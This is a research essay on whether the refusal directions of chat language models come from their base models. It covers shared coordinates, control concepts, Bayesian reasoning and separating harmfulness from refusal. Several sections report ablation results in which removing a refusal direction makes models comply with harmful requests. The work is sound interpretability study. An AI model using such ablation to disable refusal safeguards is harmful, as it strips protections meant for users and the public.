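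A match is still not inevitable. Although the base and chat weights of Llama-3.1-8B differ by about 3%, Du and colleagues found different refusal directions in the two models, along with highly similar truthfulness directions. In the formula, Δ was small relative to the truthfulness direction but not to the refusal direction. So the claim that almost *any* direction would look shared is too strong. Inheritance makes a match likely for directions that fine-tuning would not be expected to change much, but fine-tuning would be expected to change the refusal direction.

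### Why the coordinates survive fine-tuning

Comparing the vectors also requires the two models to share coordinates, because one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what a model does. To see why the rotation makes no difference, write one layer's contribution as F(x) = W_out g(W_in x), where W_in reads from the stream, W_out writes to it and g is some nonlinear function. Take any rotation matrix Q, for which QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Replace x with Qx, W_in with W_in Qᵀ and W_out with Q W_out. The stream after the layer is then

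Qx + Q W_out g(W_in QᵀQx) = Q(x + F(x))

which is the old stream, rotated. If every layer gets the same treatment, along with the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions, the model's predictions stay the same.

Predicting text therefore doesn't favour any one orientation of the stream. The orientation depends on the random initial weights and chance events in training, so a second pretraining run will normally arrive at a different one. For instance, *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) found that two small models trained from different random seeds represented concepts in frames about 90° apart.

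Normalization complicates this. Most current models use RMSNorm, which divides the activation by a measure of its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rotation doesn't change the length, but it mixes coordinates that have different gains. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that the symmetry holds once the gains are moved into the neighbouring weight matrices, which doesn't change what the model computes. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) gives a formula for rewriting LayerNorm as RMSNorm, after which any rotation is possible again.

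Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which coordinate changes are still possible if the gains stay where they are. Both RMSNorm and LayerNorm allow the coordinates to be reordered. RMSNorm also allows the sign of any coordinate to be flipped, while LayerNorm only allows all the signs to be flipped together. The usual optimizer, AdamW, imposes a similar restriction because it scales each weight's step using a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Reordering and sign flips preserve these averages, but a general rotation doesn't. The axes therefore matter during training, although the finished model's function can be written in any rotated coordinates.

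Even the smaller set of symmetries can ruin a comparison. Flipping a random half of a vector's signs gives it an average cosine of 0 with the original. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in this way. In these steering tests, a refusal steering vector relabelled to match kept its effect to within 0.00002, but the ten largest coordinates before and after relabelling had almost none in common.

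Fine-tuning has little tendency to undo the base model's arrangement of directions. All rotated versions of a model have the same loss, so the gradient has no component in the direction of rotation. Some drift is still possible because AdamW doesn't follow the gradient exactly. Reordering coordinates in small steps would be even harder, because the intermediate models would normally work badly.

Sweeney checked this on released models of up to 1.5 billion parameters by pairing each coordinate of one model with the coordinate of the other that behaved most like it on the same text. For base models and their instruction-tuned versions, the procedure paired 100% of coordinates with the same coordinate in the other model. For a Qwen2.5 base model and a version trained further on mathematics, it did so for 96.2%. The method could also identify a model's ancestry. A DeepSeek model fine-tuned from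 Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B matched its parent in every coordinate, a close relative of the parent in 91.5%, and Qwen2-1.5B, which came from a separate pretraining run, in 0.2%.

The main experiment in *Shadow-FT* was meant to improve fine-tuning, but it is also further evidence that base and chat models have similarly arranged coordinates. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 2,000 examples and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. With Qwen-3-4B, this raised the chat model's average score on 19 benchmarks from 68.0 to 69.4, whereas fine-tuning the chat model directly lowered it to 65.7. If the two models' coordinates were arranged differently, adding the weight changes would amount to adding noise.

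But shared coordinates don't ensure that everything transfers. Sweeney moved LoRA adapters for classifying film reviews between the Qwen2.5 base model and its mathematics version without realigning them. Moving one from the mathematics model to the base model raised accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844. Moving one the other way raised it only from 0.630 to 0.654, and realigning the coordinates did not help. Du and colleagues copied activations for factual statements between a base model and its chat version. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but the reverse often failed. Refusal directions showed the opposite pattern. Two models share coordinates equally, so sharing them can't explain why transfer works better one way than the other, or why the better way differs between facts and refusal. What the models learned must also matter.

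### What each reading predicts

According to the learned-refusal reading, the base model contains a mechanism for refusing, and according to the repurposing reading, it contains a representation of something such as harmfulness.

Both theories are compatible with the inherited-basis reading. A base model might sometimes refuse, might also represent harmfulness separately, and might share nearly all its directions with its chat model because the two have the same coordinates. The inherited-basis reading is an objection to using matching directions as evidence for either theory, not a theory of where refusal comes from. Under inheritance alone, the base model would have neither a refusal mechanism nor a representation of harm that fine-tuning put to use. To test either theory, we need experiments where it predicts a different result from inheritance alone.

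| Control | Learned-refusal reading | Repurposing reading | Inheritance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for other concepts, in the same pair of models | Refusal matches well; other concepts need not | Harmfulness matches well; other concepts need not | Most directions match, including those unrelated to safety |
| Prompts that vary refusal while harmfulness stays fixed, and the reverse | The base model has a refusal direction that causes its own refusals and matches the chat model's | The harmfulness direction matches; the base model has no working refusal direction | Both can match if the base model separates the prompts at all, but the base directions don't control refusal |
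| Unrelated pretraining runs, coordinates left as they are | No match | No match | No match |
| Unrelated pretraining runs, after a rotation fitted on ordinary text | Refusal directions match better than control directions | Harmfulness directions match better than control directions | No special match for refusal or harmfulness |
| Pretraining without examples of refusal | The base model stops refusing and the match weakens | Little effect if the model still recognizes harm | Little effect |
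| Fine-tuning to refuse an arbitrary harmless topic, such as birds | The new refusals use the base model's refusal direction | The new refusals depend on the base model's direction for birds | The directions for birds match, but the refusals need not depend on the base model's |

The table describes each reading in its pure form, so several of the predictions need qualifying. In the comparison with other concepts, a good match for every direction would be compatible with both theories, but the match between refusal directions would no longer be evidence for either. For unrelated runs with unaligned coordinates, all the readings predict a failure to match, so a cosine near 0 isn't evidence against a shared mechanism. The rotation in the following row is usually an orthogonal Procrustes map, the rotation (reflection allowed) that best aligns one model's activations with the other's on the same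 inputs. If the refusal directions match after this rotation, inherited coordinates can't be the reason. But the match could still result from similar topics in the two models' pretraining texts, so this comparison also needs control directions.

The experiments that change the training let researchers choose what the model could have learned and when, but they also introduce other differences. Removing refusals from the pretraining data may also remove related text, such as apologies and admissions of ignorance, and a weaker match might reflect that loss.

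### How much a match should change a belief

Bayes' rule shows why a result that fits a theory can still be weak evidence for it. Let H be the claim that the base model already had the mechanism by which its chat model refuses. If E is an experimental result, then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not H) P(not H)]

All the numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Start with a probability of 50% for H, and let E be a high cosine between the base and chat directions. If H is true, a high cosine is very likely, say 0.95. But because the models share coordinates and fine-tuning is a small change, it is also likely if H is false, say 0.90. The probability of H after the result is

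0.95 × 0.5 / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 0.5) = 0.51

The experiment came out exactly as H predicts and moved the probability by about one percentage point.

Now take a result that inheritance alone would seldom produce. Suppose that, with harmfulness held fixed, ablating the base model's own refusal direction stops refusals in both models, while matched control directions have no effect. Give this a probability of 0.8 if H is true and 0.1 if it is false. Then

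0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89

If H is true, this result has a probability of 0.8, compared with 0.95 for the high cosine. It is still stronger evidence for H, because it would be surprising if H were false.

Repeating the cosine test in more models helps little. Each success multiplies the odds of H by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Ten successes would raise the probability from 50% to 63%, and it would take 39 to match the single more selective experiment. Even these figures assume that the successes are independent, which they aren't, since the same inheritance could produce all of them.

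A low cosine would be stronger evidence than a high one. With the same numbers, a low cosine has a probability of 0.05 if H is true and 0.10 if it is false, so finding one would lower the probability of H from 50% to 33%. On these numbers, the mismatch that Du and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B should count for more than a match in another pair of models. The real likelihoods are unknown, and the most important one to estimate is how often directions match when the base model had no mechanism for the behaviour. Researchers can begin to measure that by running the same comparison on concepts other than refusal.

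## Comparing refusal with directions for other concepts

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) made an early comparison of this kind, six months before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction. The researchers computed steering vectors for seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct, in both Llama 2 7B and its chat model. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer shows the behaviour and the other doesn't. The cosine similarity between the two models' vectors declined in later layers, apart from a peak between layers 7 and 15. Vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15. The researchers took this as a sign that the two models represent information similarly in general. On that reading, the transfer of the refusal vector is not evidence about refusal in particular.

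To learn something about refusal, we need to know whether its direction matches more closely between the base and fine-tuned models than control directions do. Control directions are directions for other concepts that researchers extract and compare in the same way. Small differences in procedure can change a cosine similarity more than fine-tuning does, so treating refusal and the controls differently could make refusal look unusually well preserved or unusually changed.

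### Making the comparison fair

The base and chat directions should come from the same layer, because a concept's direction changes from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured this change for 17 concepts in 29 base models. For each concept, Henry located the range of layers around each peak in how well the activations separate, and compared the difference in means at the start and end of each range. The average cosine was 0.285, compared with 0.970 for repeated estimates of the same direction. A base direction from one layer and a chat direction from a much later one could therefore have a low cosine even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* has a clear example of this layer effect. Three of the steering vectors for Gemma-3 12B had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another, but a fourth,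 from layer 3, matched none of them.

For each model, researchers usually choose the layer where a direction works best. That makes sense for steering, but for a comparison it is safer to fix the layer in advance or report the cosine similarity at every layer.

The token position and the text before it should match too. By the last token of a chat template, the model has processed markers that signal the start of a reply, which a bare instruction lacks. Researchers can avoid this difference by giving both models identical text. Since a base model may handle a chat template badly, the comparison is worth running twice, once with bare instructions in both models and once with the template in both.

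Control prompts can also show how much similarity comes from the format. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared activations for prompts that models refuse for lack of knowledge with activations for prompts they refuse for safety, and made the same comparison between matched control prompts. In 213 matched sets of four prompts, tested in six models, the controls resembled each other more than the refusals did at every layer. Without the controls, researchers could have attributed ordinary similarity between prompts to refusal.

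Activations also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to any concept. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that residual-stream activations in several models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, share a common bias, so even activations from different texts have a positive average cosine. A difference in means cancels this bias, but it doesn't cancel the few coordinates with very large values if their means differ between the two sets of prompts. If two perpendicular directions of length 1 each gain an extra coordinate with a value of 3, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.9. One can test for this effect by leaving out the largest coordinates, or by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation (using the same standard deviations for both models), and checking whether the cosine remains high.

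Finally, a direction that researchers can't estimate reliably can't match anything well. Write each estimate as r + e, where r is the direction that unlimited prompts would give and e is the error from using a limited sample. If the errors are independent of each other and of r, two estimates from separate halves of the prompts have a cosine of about

R = ‖r‖² / (‖r‖² + ‖e‖²)

and estimates from two models, made with different prompts, have a cosine of about

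measured cosine = true cosine × √(R_base × R_chat)

If R is 0.7 in the base model and 0.9 in the chat model, even identical directions would have a measured cosine of only 0.79. If the final directions use all the prompts instead of half, their reliability rises to 2R/(1 + R), so 0.7 becomes 0.82.

This correction can be small for refusal in a chat model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* estimated a refusal direction from each of 100 small random subsets of prompts, at a fixed layer and position. The estimates had an average cosine of 0.96 with a reference direction, with a minimum of 0.90. The same may not hold for a base model or a weaker concept, so each direction in each model needs its own estimate of R. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses a different measure, the average cosine between the steering vector and the difference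 for each pair of prompts. This measure shows how well a single direction fits individual examples, but it depends on how the prompts are paired, and harmful and harmless requests often have no natural pairing.

### A direction that means nothing

The sharpest test of the inherited-basis reading uses a direction with no meaning at all. Take a few hundred harmless prompts, split them at random into halves A and B, and compute

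v = mean(h | A) − mean(h | B)

in both models. No concept distinguishes the halves. But v isn't zero, because the halves differ by accident. One may contain more questions about cookery, for instance, or slightly longer sentences. If δ is again the change that fine-tuning makes to each activation, then

v_chat = v_base + mean(δ | A) − mean(δ | B)

When fine-tuning shifts all harmless prompts in nearly the same way, the last two terms cancel and the meaningless directions match.

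Suppose the base model's activations are (3, 1) and (1, 2) for the prompts in A, and (0, 1) and (2, −2) for those in B. The means are (2, 1.5) and (1, −0.5), so their difference is v_base = (1, 2). Fine-tuning adds 5 to the second coordinate for every prompt and 0.2 to the first coordinate for the first prompt in A. Then v_chat = (1.1, 2), and its cosine with v_base is 0.999. This high cosine does not show that the model learned the difference between A and B in pretraining.

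In a real pair of models, the average cosine over a few hundred random splits measures how well fine-tuning preserves arbitrary differences between prompts. If that average were 0.97, a cosine of 0.90 between the refusal directions would be unimpressive, because fine-tuning would have preserved the refusal direction less well than it preserved the directions from random splits on average.

The meaningless directions match because both models are given the same prompts, with the same accidental differences between the groups of prompts. If researchers compute the base direction from one set of prompts and the chat direction from another, these differences are independent and the cosine averages about 0, although individual splits will scatter more widely than the chance formula 1/√d suggests. Directions for a real concept should still match when the prompts differ.

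| Direction | Same prompts in both models | Different prompts in each model |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of harmless prompts | High, if the models process the prompts alike | About 0 |
| Concept that fine-tuning left alone | High | High, up to the limit set by reliability |
| Concept that fine-tuning changed | Lower | Lower |

Shared accidents also raise the cosine between directions for real concepts. If both models' directions have the same reliability R, their true cosine is c and the accidental parts have a cosine of m, the measured cosine is

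R × c + (1 − R) × m

With R = 0.96, accidental parts that match perfectly contribute only 0.04. With R = 0.6, they contribute 0.40, so two models' directions for a weakly represented concept would look moderately similar even if they were really perpendicular. Using the same prompts in both models therefore inflates similarity most for weak concepts, and could make refusal look less shared than weak controls when it isn't. Using different prompts in each model removes this bias but doesn't rule out inheritance, because a preserved difference between cookery and gardening would also survive the change of prompts. To rule out inheritance, researchers need controls that represent meaningful concepts.

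### Truthfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1

Du and colleagues compared refusal with one such control, truthfulness, in three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, Meta's instruct model, and a Tulu 3 model that other developers made from the same base model using only supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Their truthfulness direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones, such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They used six sets of statements on subjects such as cities, chemical symbols and the countries where inventors lived. They tested each direction on a set they hadn't used to compute it. The directions from the three models had high cosine similarity with one another.

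When the base model's direction was used to classify statements from the instruct model's activations, its accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher than that of the instruct model's own direction. In the SFT model, it was between 0.4 points lower and 2.2 points higher. The base direction did better than the model's own in eight of the twelve comparisons.

The base model's truth direction also worked for steering the fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues asked each model whether a statement was true and used the direction to push it towards the wrong answer. They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change in the difference between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". In the instruct model, the effect of the model's own direction ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, depending on the set of statements, and the effect of the base direction differed from it by at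 most 0.04. In the SFT model, the gap was at most 0.02.

Du and colleagues repeated the truthfulness experiments with the base and instruct versions of Mistral-7B. The base model's direction did between 0.2 points worse and 4.7 points better than the instruct model's own direction at classifying the instruct model's activations, and the steering effects of the two directions differed by at most 0.02. The researchers excluded the Mistral SFT model because it did no better than guessing.

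For refusal, the direction in each model was the difference in mean activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, taken at the most effective layer and token position. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from both fine-tuned models. The refusal rates below come from interventions on these models and on Qwen and Gemma.

| Model | Source of direction | Harmful prompts, before and after ablation | Harmless prompts, before and after addition |
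|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | Own | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Own | 0.99 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B SFT | Base | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | Own | 0.98 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | SFT | 0.98 → 0.36 | 0.00 → 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | Base | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.08 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Own | 0.85 → 0.04 | 0.03 → 0.68 |
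| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | Base | 0.85 → 0.13 | 0.03 → 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | Own | 0.98 → 0.00 | 0.02 → 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruct | Base | 0.98 → 0.87 | 0.02 → 0.09 |

One way to compare these rows is to divide the effect of the base direction by the effect of the model's own direction. For refusal, this gives 3% for ablation and 8% for addition in Llama's instruct model, and 11% and 10% in Gemma. For truthfulness in Llama's instruct model, it gives between 96% and 106%.

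Du and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning changes the refusal direction and that forward transfer is limited, and they counted Qwen as confirmation. That is reasonable for addition, where the base direction has 37% of the effect of Qwen's own. But transfer to Qwen is closer to a success than a failure on the ablation test. Ablating the base direction lowers Qwen's refusal rate from 0.85 to 0.13, which is 89% of the reduction from ablating Qwen's own direction.

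The truthfulness direction carries over almost perfectly between the base and fine-tuned models, so mismatched coordinates can't explain why the refusal direction doesn't. This difference counts against the idea that every direction looks shared after fine-tuning. It counts equally against the idea that Llama's refusal direction was complete in the base model and that fine-tuning left it unchanged.

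The contrast has a narrow basis, however. The six sets of statements all test one control concept, truthfulness, and Du and colleagues tested both truthfulness and refusal only in the Llama family. Fine-tuning might also be expected to leave the concept of truthfulness alone. It would be useful to know how well directions transfer for something else that fine-tuning deliberately changes, such as politeness or the habit of answering a question instead of continuing it.

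The result for the SFT model is harder to interpret. Adding the base direction made it refuse 85% of harmless prompts, but made the base model refuse only 59%. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model may be more inclined to refuse in general, and that later preference training reduced this tendency in the instruct model. But Meta didn't build its instruct model from the Tulu SFT model, so the two differ in much more than one stage of training. Adding random vectors of the same length would show whether the SFT model starts refusing whenever its activations are disturbed.

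Ablating the SFT direction in the instruct model reduced refusals from 0.98 to 0.36. So two developers fine-tuned the same base model separately, and their refusal directions share much that the base model's own refusal direction largely lacks. Perhaps both fine-tuning runs used something in the base model that a difference in means on harmful and harmless prompts doesn't pick up. Or the developers may have trained on similar examples, in which case the resemblance comes from fine-tuning.

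### Could the extraction explain the low cosine?

Choosing the best layer separately for each model can't explain the low cosine in Llama, because the best layer was 11 in all three versions. But Du and colleagues did use different token positions: the fourth-to-last prompt token in the base model, the second-to-last in the SFT model and the last in the instruct model.

The prompts also differed. The fine-tuned models were given their official chat templates, while the base model was given plain labels for the user and the assistant. The base model's direction comes from the fourth token from the end of the prompt, which is probably at or near the end of the instruction, because little more than the word "Assistant" and a colon comes after it. The instruct model's direction comes from the last token of its template, immediately before the reply. This difference in position could lower the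 cosine similarity between the two directions, regardless of what fine-tuning changed.

The truthfulness directions did not have this problem, because Du and colleagues took them from the same layer and from the last token of the statement in every version of Llama. Part of the contrast between truthfulness and refusal may therefore come from differences in how the directions were extracted.

In Gemma, Du and colleagues used layer 23 and the last token in both models, yet forward transfer was still poor, so transfer can fail even when the numbered position is the same. But the two prompts ended differently. The base model's ended with "assistant" and a colon, while Gemma's official template calls the respondent "model". In Qwen, the layer and position were the same and the base model's prompt closely followed the chat template. Extraction was most closely matched in this pair, and ablation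 also transferred best. That could be a coincidence, since Qwen is also by far the smallest of the three models and its pretraining data may have included instruction data. Still, it is a good reason to repeat the Llama experiment with identical prompts and positions.

Repeating the comparison would take little extra work, because Du and colleagues' procedure already computes candidate directions at every layer and position. One could run the same text through the base and instruct models and compare their directions at each of the last few tokens. A high cosine at matched tokens would mean that the original mismatch came mostly from the positions and templates. If the cosine stayed low while truthfulness directions from the same tokens matched across the models, the evidence for a real change in refusal would be much stronger.

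*Beyond Shallow Alignment* provides some evidence that the change is real. It compares the refusal directions of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with those of versions fine-tuned in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by reasoning, and by preference training. The comparison covers every layer, so the differences don't come from choosing different layers for different models. In all three model families, all three methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's. The directions from training on plain answers and from preference training were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning.

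The result depends on the training method, which has no obvious explanation if fine-tuning only strengthened a direction that was already complete after pretraining. But training a model to reason before it answers might change its directions for many concepts. The study has no control concepts, so it can't show whether the refusal direction moved further than others.

The base model's refusal direction also barely controls refusal in the base model itself. Ablating it there reduces the refusal rate from 0.21 to 0.17, a difference of 4 prompts out of 100. Adding it does cause refusals. But if it has so little to do with the base model's unaided refusals, we can't tell much from its failure to stop refusals in the instruct model. The base model may refuse by some other mechanism that the difference in means missed, and that mechanism might or might not carry over to the instruct model.

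### Fitting this to the 2024 results

The low cosine in Llama doesn't contradict the separation that Arditi and colleagues found in base models, because even a small positive cosine can be enough to separate base activations along the chat direction.

The 2024 steering experiments on base models are harder to reconcile with the new results because they included the same Gemma and Qwen models. In Gemma's base model, the direction from either the base or the instruct model could remove or cause refusals, but Du and colleagues found that the base direction had little effect on the instruct model.

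This can happen even if both models use exactly the same rule for refusing. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two coordinates is above 0.6, and fine-tuning changes only the activations:

| Prompts | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The base direction is (1, 0) and the chat direction is (3, 3), with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Ablating the base direction from the base model's activation for harmful prompts leaves (0, 0), and ablating the chat direction leaves (0.5, −0.5). The coordinates sum to 0 in both cases, so the base model stops refusing. Adding the base direction to its activation for harmless prompts gives a sum of 1, and adding the chat direction gives 6, so it refuses either way.

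Ablating the chat model's own direction from its harmful activation leaves (0, 0), and the model complies. Ablating the base direction instead leaves (0, 2), and the model still refuses, because the second coordinate, which fine-tuning brought into use, is enough by itself to cause refusal. Adding the base direction to the harmless activation gives (0, −1), and the model still complies, because fine-tuning moved harmless prompts further from the refusal threshold. Adding the chat model's own direction instead gives (2, 2), and the model refuses.

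All eight outcomes match what researchers found in Gemma. In the example, the base model already had the rule but used only half of it, and fine-tuning made it use the other half. So a failure of forward transfer doesn't show that fine-tuning built refusal from nothing. Other arrangements would produce the same outcomes, so the match isn't evidence that Gemma works like the example.

The two sets of experiments agree on LLaMA 1, where ablating the base direction also didn't stop the chat model from refusing. The vectors that transferred in Llama 2 came from questions with a refusing and a complying answer, and distinguished the two answers, while Du and colleagues' refusal vectors distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Fine-tuning could change when a model refuses without changing its representation of what a refusal looks like.

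### Ranking refusal among twenty controls

With a single control concept, refusal has a 50% chance of coming last even if it is not special. A larger set of controls allows a proper test. The following procedure uses 20 controls, and all its cosines are invented.

1. Before looking at any results, choose 20 contrasts, such as French and English, formal and casual, past and future tense, true and false statements, or cookery and gardening. Include several that fine-tuning probably changes, such as polite and blunt requests.
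2. Fix one layer, one token position and one prompt format for both models. Give every contrast the same number of prompts.
3. Compute the base direction from half of the prompts and the chat direction from the other half. Then swap the halves and average the two cosines.
4. Estimate each direction's reliability, correct the cosine for it, and replace any contrast that is too unreliable to correct sensibly.
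5. Rank refusal among all 21 directions.

Suppose the controls have these cosines between the base and chat models:

0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.85, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.75, 0.72, 0.69, 0.65, 0.58

| Cosine for refusal | Rank | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1st of 21 | Fine-tuning preserved refusal better than every control. Inheritance alone would seldom produce this. |
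| 0.83 | 13th of 21 | Refusal is an ordinary direction. The match is no evidence that refusal was learned in pretraining, and no evidence against it. |
| 0.31 | 21st of 21 | Fine-tuning changed refusal more than every control. The chat model's direction wasn't carried over unchanged. |

Refusal's cosine of 0.83 is far above chance, but 12 of these 20 controls match better, so it is weaker evidence than it would look by itself.

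If refusal were no different from the 20 controls, each rank would be equally likely, and refusal would come first with a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8%. Twenty is therefore close to the smallest number of controls that can meet the usual 5% standard, but only for testing whether refusal is unusually well preserved. A test that also counts an unusually poor match needs 39 controls, so that the first and last places together have a probability of 2/40, or 5%. The calculation also assumes that the controls are a fair sample of directions. Twenty contrasts between pairs of topics would behave much alike and amount to far fewer than 20 separate controls.

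The length of the base direction can also distort the ranking. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular change of length 1 to a base direction of length 1, the cosine between the old and new directions is 0.71. If the base direction has length 3, the cosine is 0.95. Harmful and harmless prompts often differ greatly in topic and wording, so their difference in means may be long for reasons unrelated to refusal, which would raise refusal's rank. Researchers should therefore choose controls whose base directions are about as long as refusal's, or at least plot cosine against length and check whether refusal stands out from controls of similar length.

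They can also rank the directions by their effects, dividing each base direction's effect on the chat model by the effect of the chat model's own direction for that concept. This takes more work than comparing cosines because it requires a behaviour to measure for every concept, such as how often the model replies in French. But it would reveal a case like Gemma's, where the base direction has little effect on the chat model, whatever the cosine between the two directions.

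Even if refusal came first in both rankings, that would not show what fine-tuning had preserved. The chat model refuses the harmful prompts and not the harmless ones, so the direction could match across the two models because both represent harmfulness or because both represent refusal.

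## Separating refusal from the recognition of harmful requests

Researchers usually compute a refusal direction by subtracting a model's mean activations on harmless requests, most of which a chat model answers, from its mean activations on harmful requests, most of which a chat model refuses. The difference therefore reflects harmfulness, topic and wording as well as refusal. A base model that answered every request would still produce a direction from the same prompts, and that direction could match the chat model's.

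A simple model shows how close the match could be. Suppose an activation gains a vector a when the request is harmful and a vector b when the model is about to refuse. If the model refuses a share p of harmful requests and a share q of harmless ones, then

r = a + (p − q)b

For a base model that never refuses, r = a. For a chat model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, r = a + 0.87b. If a and b are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the two models' directions is 1/√(1 + 0.87²) = 0.75, even though the base model has no refusal signal. If the base model instead refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, with the same b, the cosine would be 0.96. But the cosine would also be 0.96 for a base model that never refuses if a were three times as long as b. The cosine alone therefore can't show whether the base model has a refusal signal.

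### Sorting prompts into four groups

To separate a from b, researchers can sort prompts by whether they are harmful and also by whether the model refuses them. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* labels the four groups HR, HC, BR and BC, for harmful or benign and refused or complied with. If these labels also stand for each group's mean activation, the two directions are

refusal, with harmfulness fixed = ½[(HR − HC) + (BR − BC)]

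harmfulness, with refusal fixed = ½[(HR − BR) + (HC − BC)]

Their sum is HR − BC, which is also the usual refusal direction for a chat model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one. More prompts from those two groups would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but wouldn't separate its parts. It also helps to compare HR − HC with BR − BC before averaging them. If they point in different directions, refusing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are different events inside the model, and the average doesn't describe either of them.

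A base model that refuses only some harmful requests suits this design because it answers many of the others, whereas a well-trained chat model answers very few. Suppose a base model refuses 48% of 200 harmful prompts and 3% of 200 harmless ones. It has then refused 96 harmful prompts and answered 104.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 96 | 104 |
| Harmless | 6 | 194 |

The mean of n activations has an average squared error of s²/n, where s² measures how widely activations scatter within a group. Suppose s² is 10 times the squared length of the direction we want (an invented figure, which researchers would have to measure). The reliability of a difference between groups of n₁ and n₂ prompts is then

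R = 1 / [1 + 10(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

This gives a reliability of 0.83 for HR − HC, which is usable, but 0.37 for BR − BC, because one of its means is computed from only six prompts. Averaging the two differences gives 0.68, which is worse than using HR − HC alone. With these counts, it is better to use HR − HC for refusal and HC − BC for harmfulness, leaving out the refused harmless prompts. Raising the reliability of BR − BC to 0.8 would take about 1,375 harmless prompts, of which the model would refuse about 41.

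Small groups are also vulnerable to labelling errors. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, a 2026 study of refusal across languages, compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 responses. The two agreed 92.5% of the time, and the judge was more likely to mistake an answer for a refusal than the reverse. If a judge mislabelled 3% of the 194 answered harmless prompts in the example as refused, it would add about six prompts to the six that were actually refused and halve the measured difference, so someone should read every response in a group that small.

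Even HR − HC may not isolate refusal, because a base model might refuse the most blatant requests and answer the milder ones. The refused and answered prompts should therefore be similar in topic and severity. A base model's responses to the same prompt also vary, so it helps to sample several and sort prompts by how often the model refuses them.

Wording becomes a confound again if the BR group is filled with harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) withdrew its claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm after finding that refusals of such prompts had exaggerated the separation.

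### Evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the four groups to study three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded activations at the last token of the instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply. At each position they computed the centres of the HR and BC groups, then checked which centre the HC and BR prompts were closer to.

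At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were mostly closer to the harmful centre, and harmless requests that it refused were mostly closer to the harmless centre. At the end of the template, prompts instead grouped by whether the model refused them, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers. Removing the template tokens that follow the instruction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and by about 15 to 17 percentage points in the other two models.

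Zhao and colleagues also report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence of separation than it seems, because they computed both directions mainly from refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts, but at different token positions. The comparison needs a control direction, such as one for topic, measured at the same two positions. The grouping of the HC and BR prompts is better evidence because it compares prompts at one position.

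Their causal test follows each request with a question that the model must answer with "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed models' answers from "No" to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

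This shows that the two directions do different things, but it is less convincing as evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. If that direction simply makes negative answers more likely, adding it would favour "No" for a harmless request, which is already the right answer, and would hide any change in judgement. The researchers also added the harmfulness direction only before the question, but had to add the refusal direction at every input token, including the template, because it had almost no effect at the instruction tokens alone.

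Later studies mostly support the separation. *HARC* (2026) found that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a similar structure in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a study of a multilingual model, compared the harmfulness direction at each layer with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The absolute cosine similarity between the two never exceeded 0.10.

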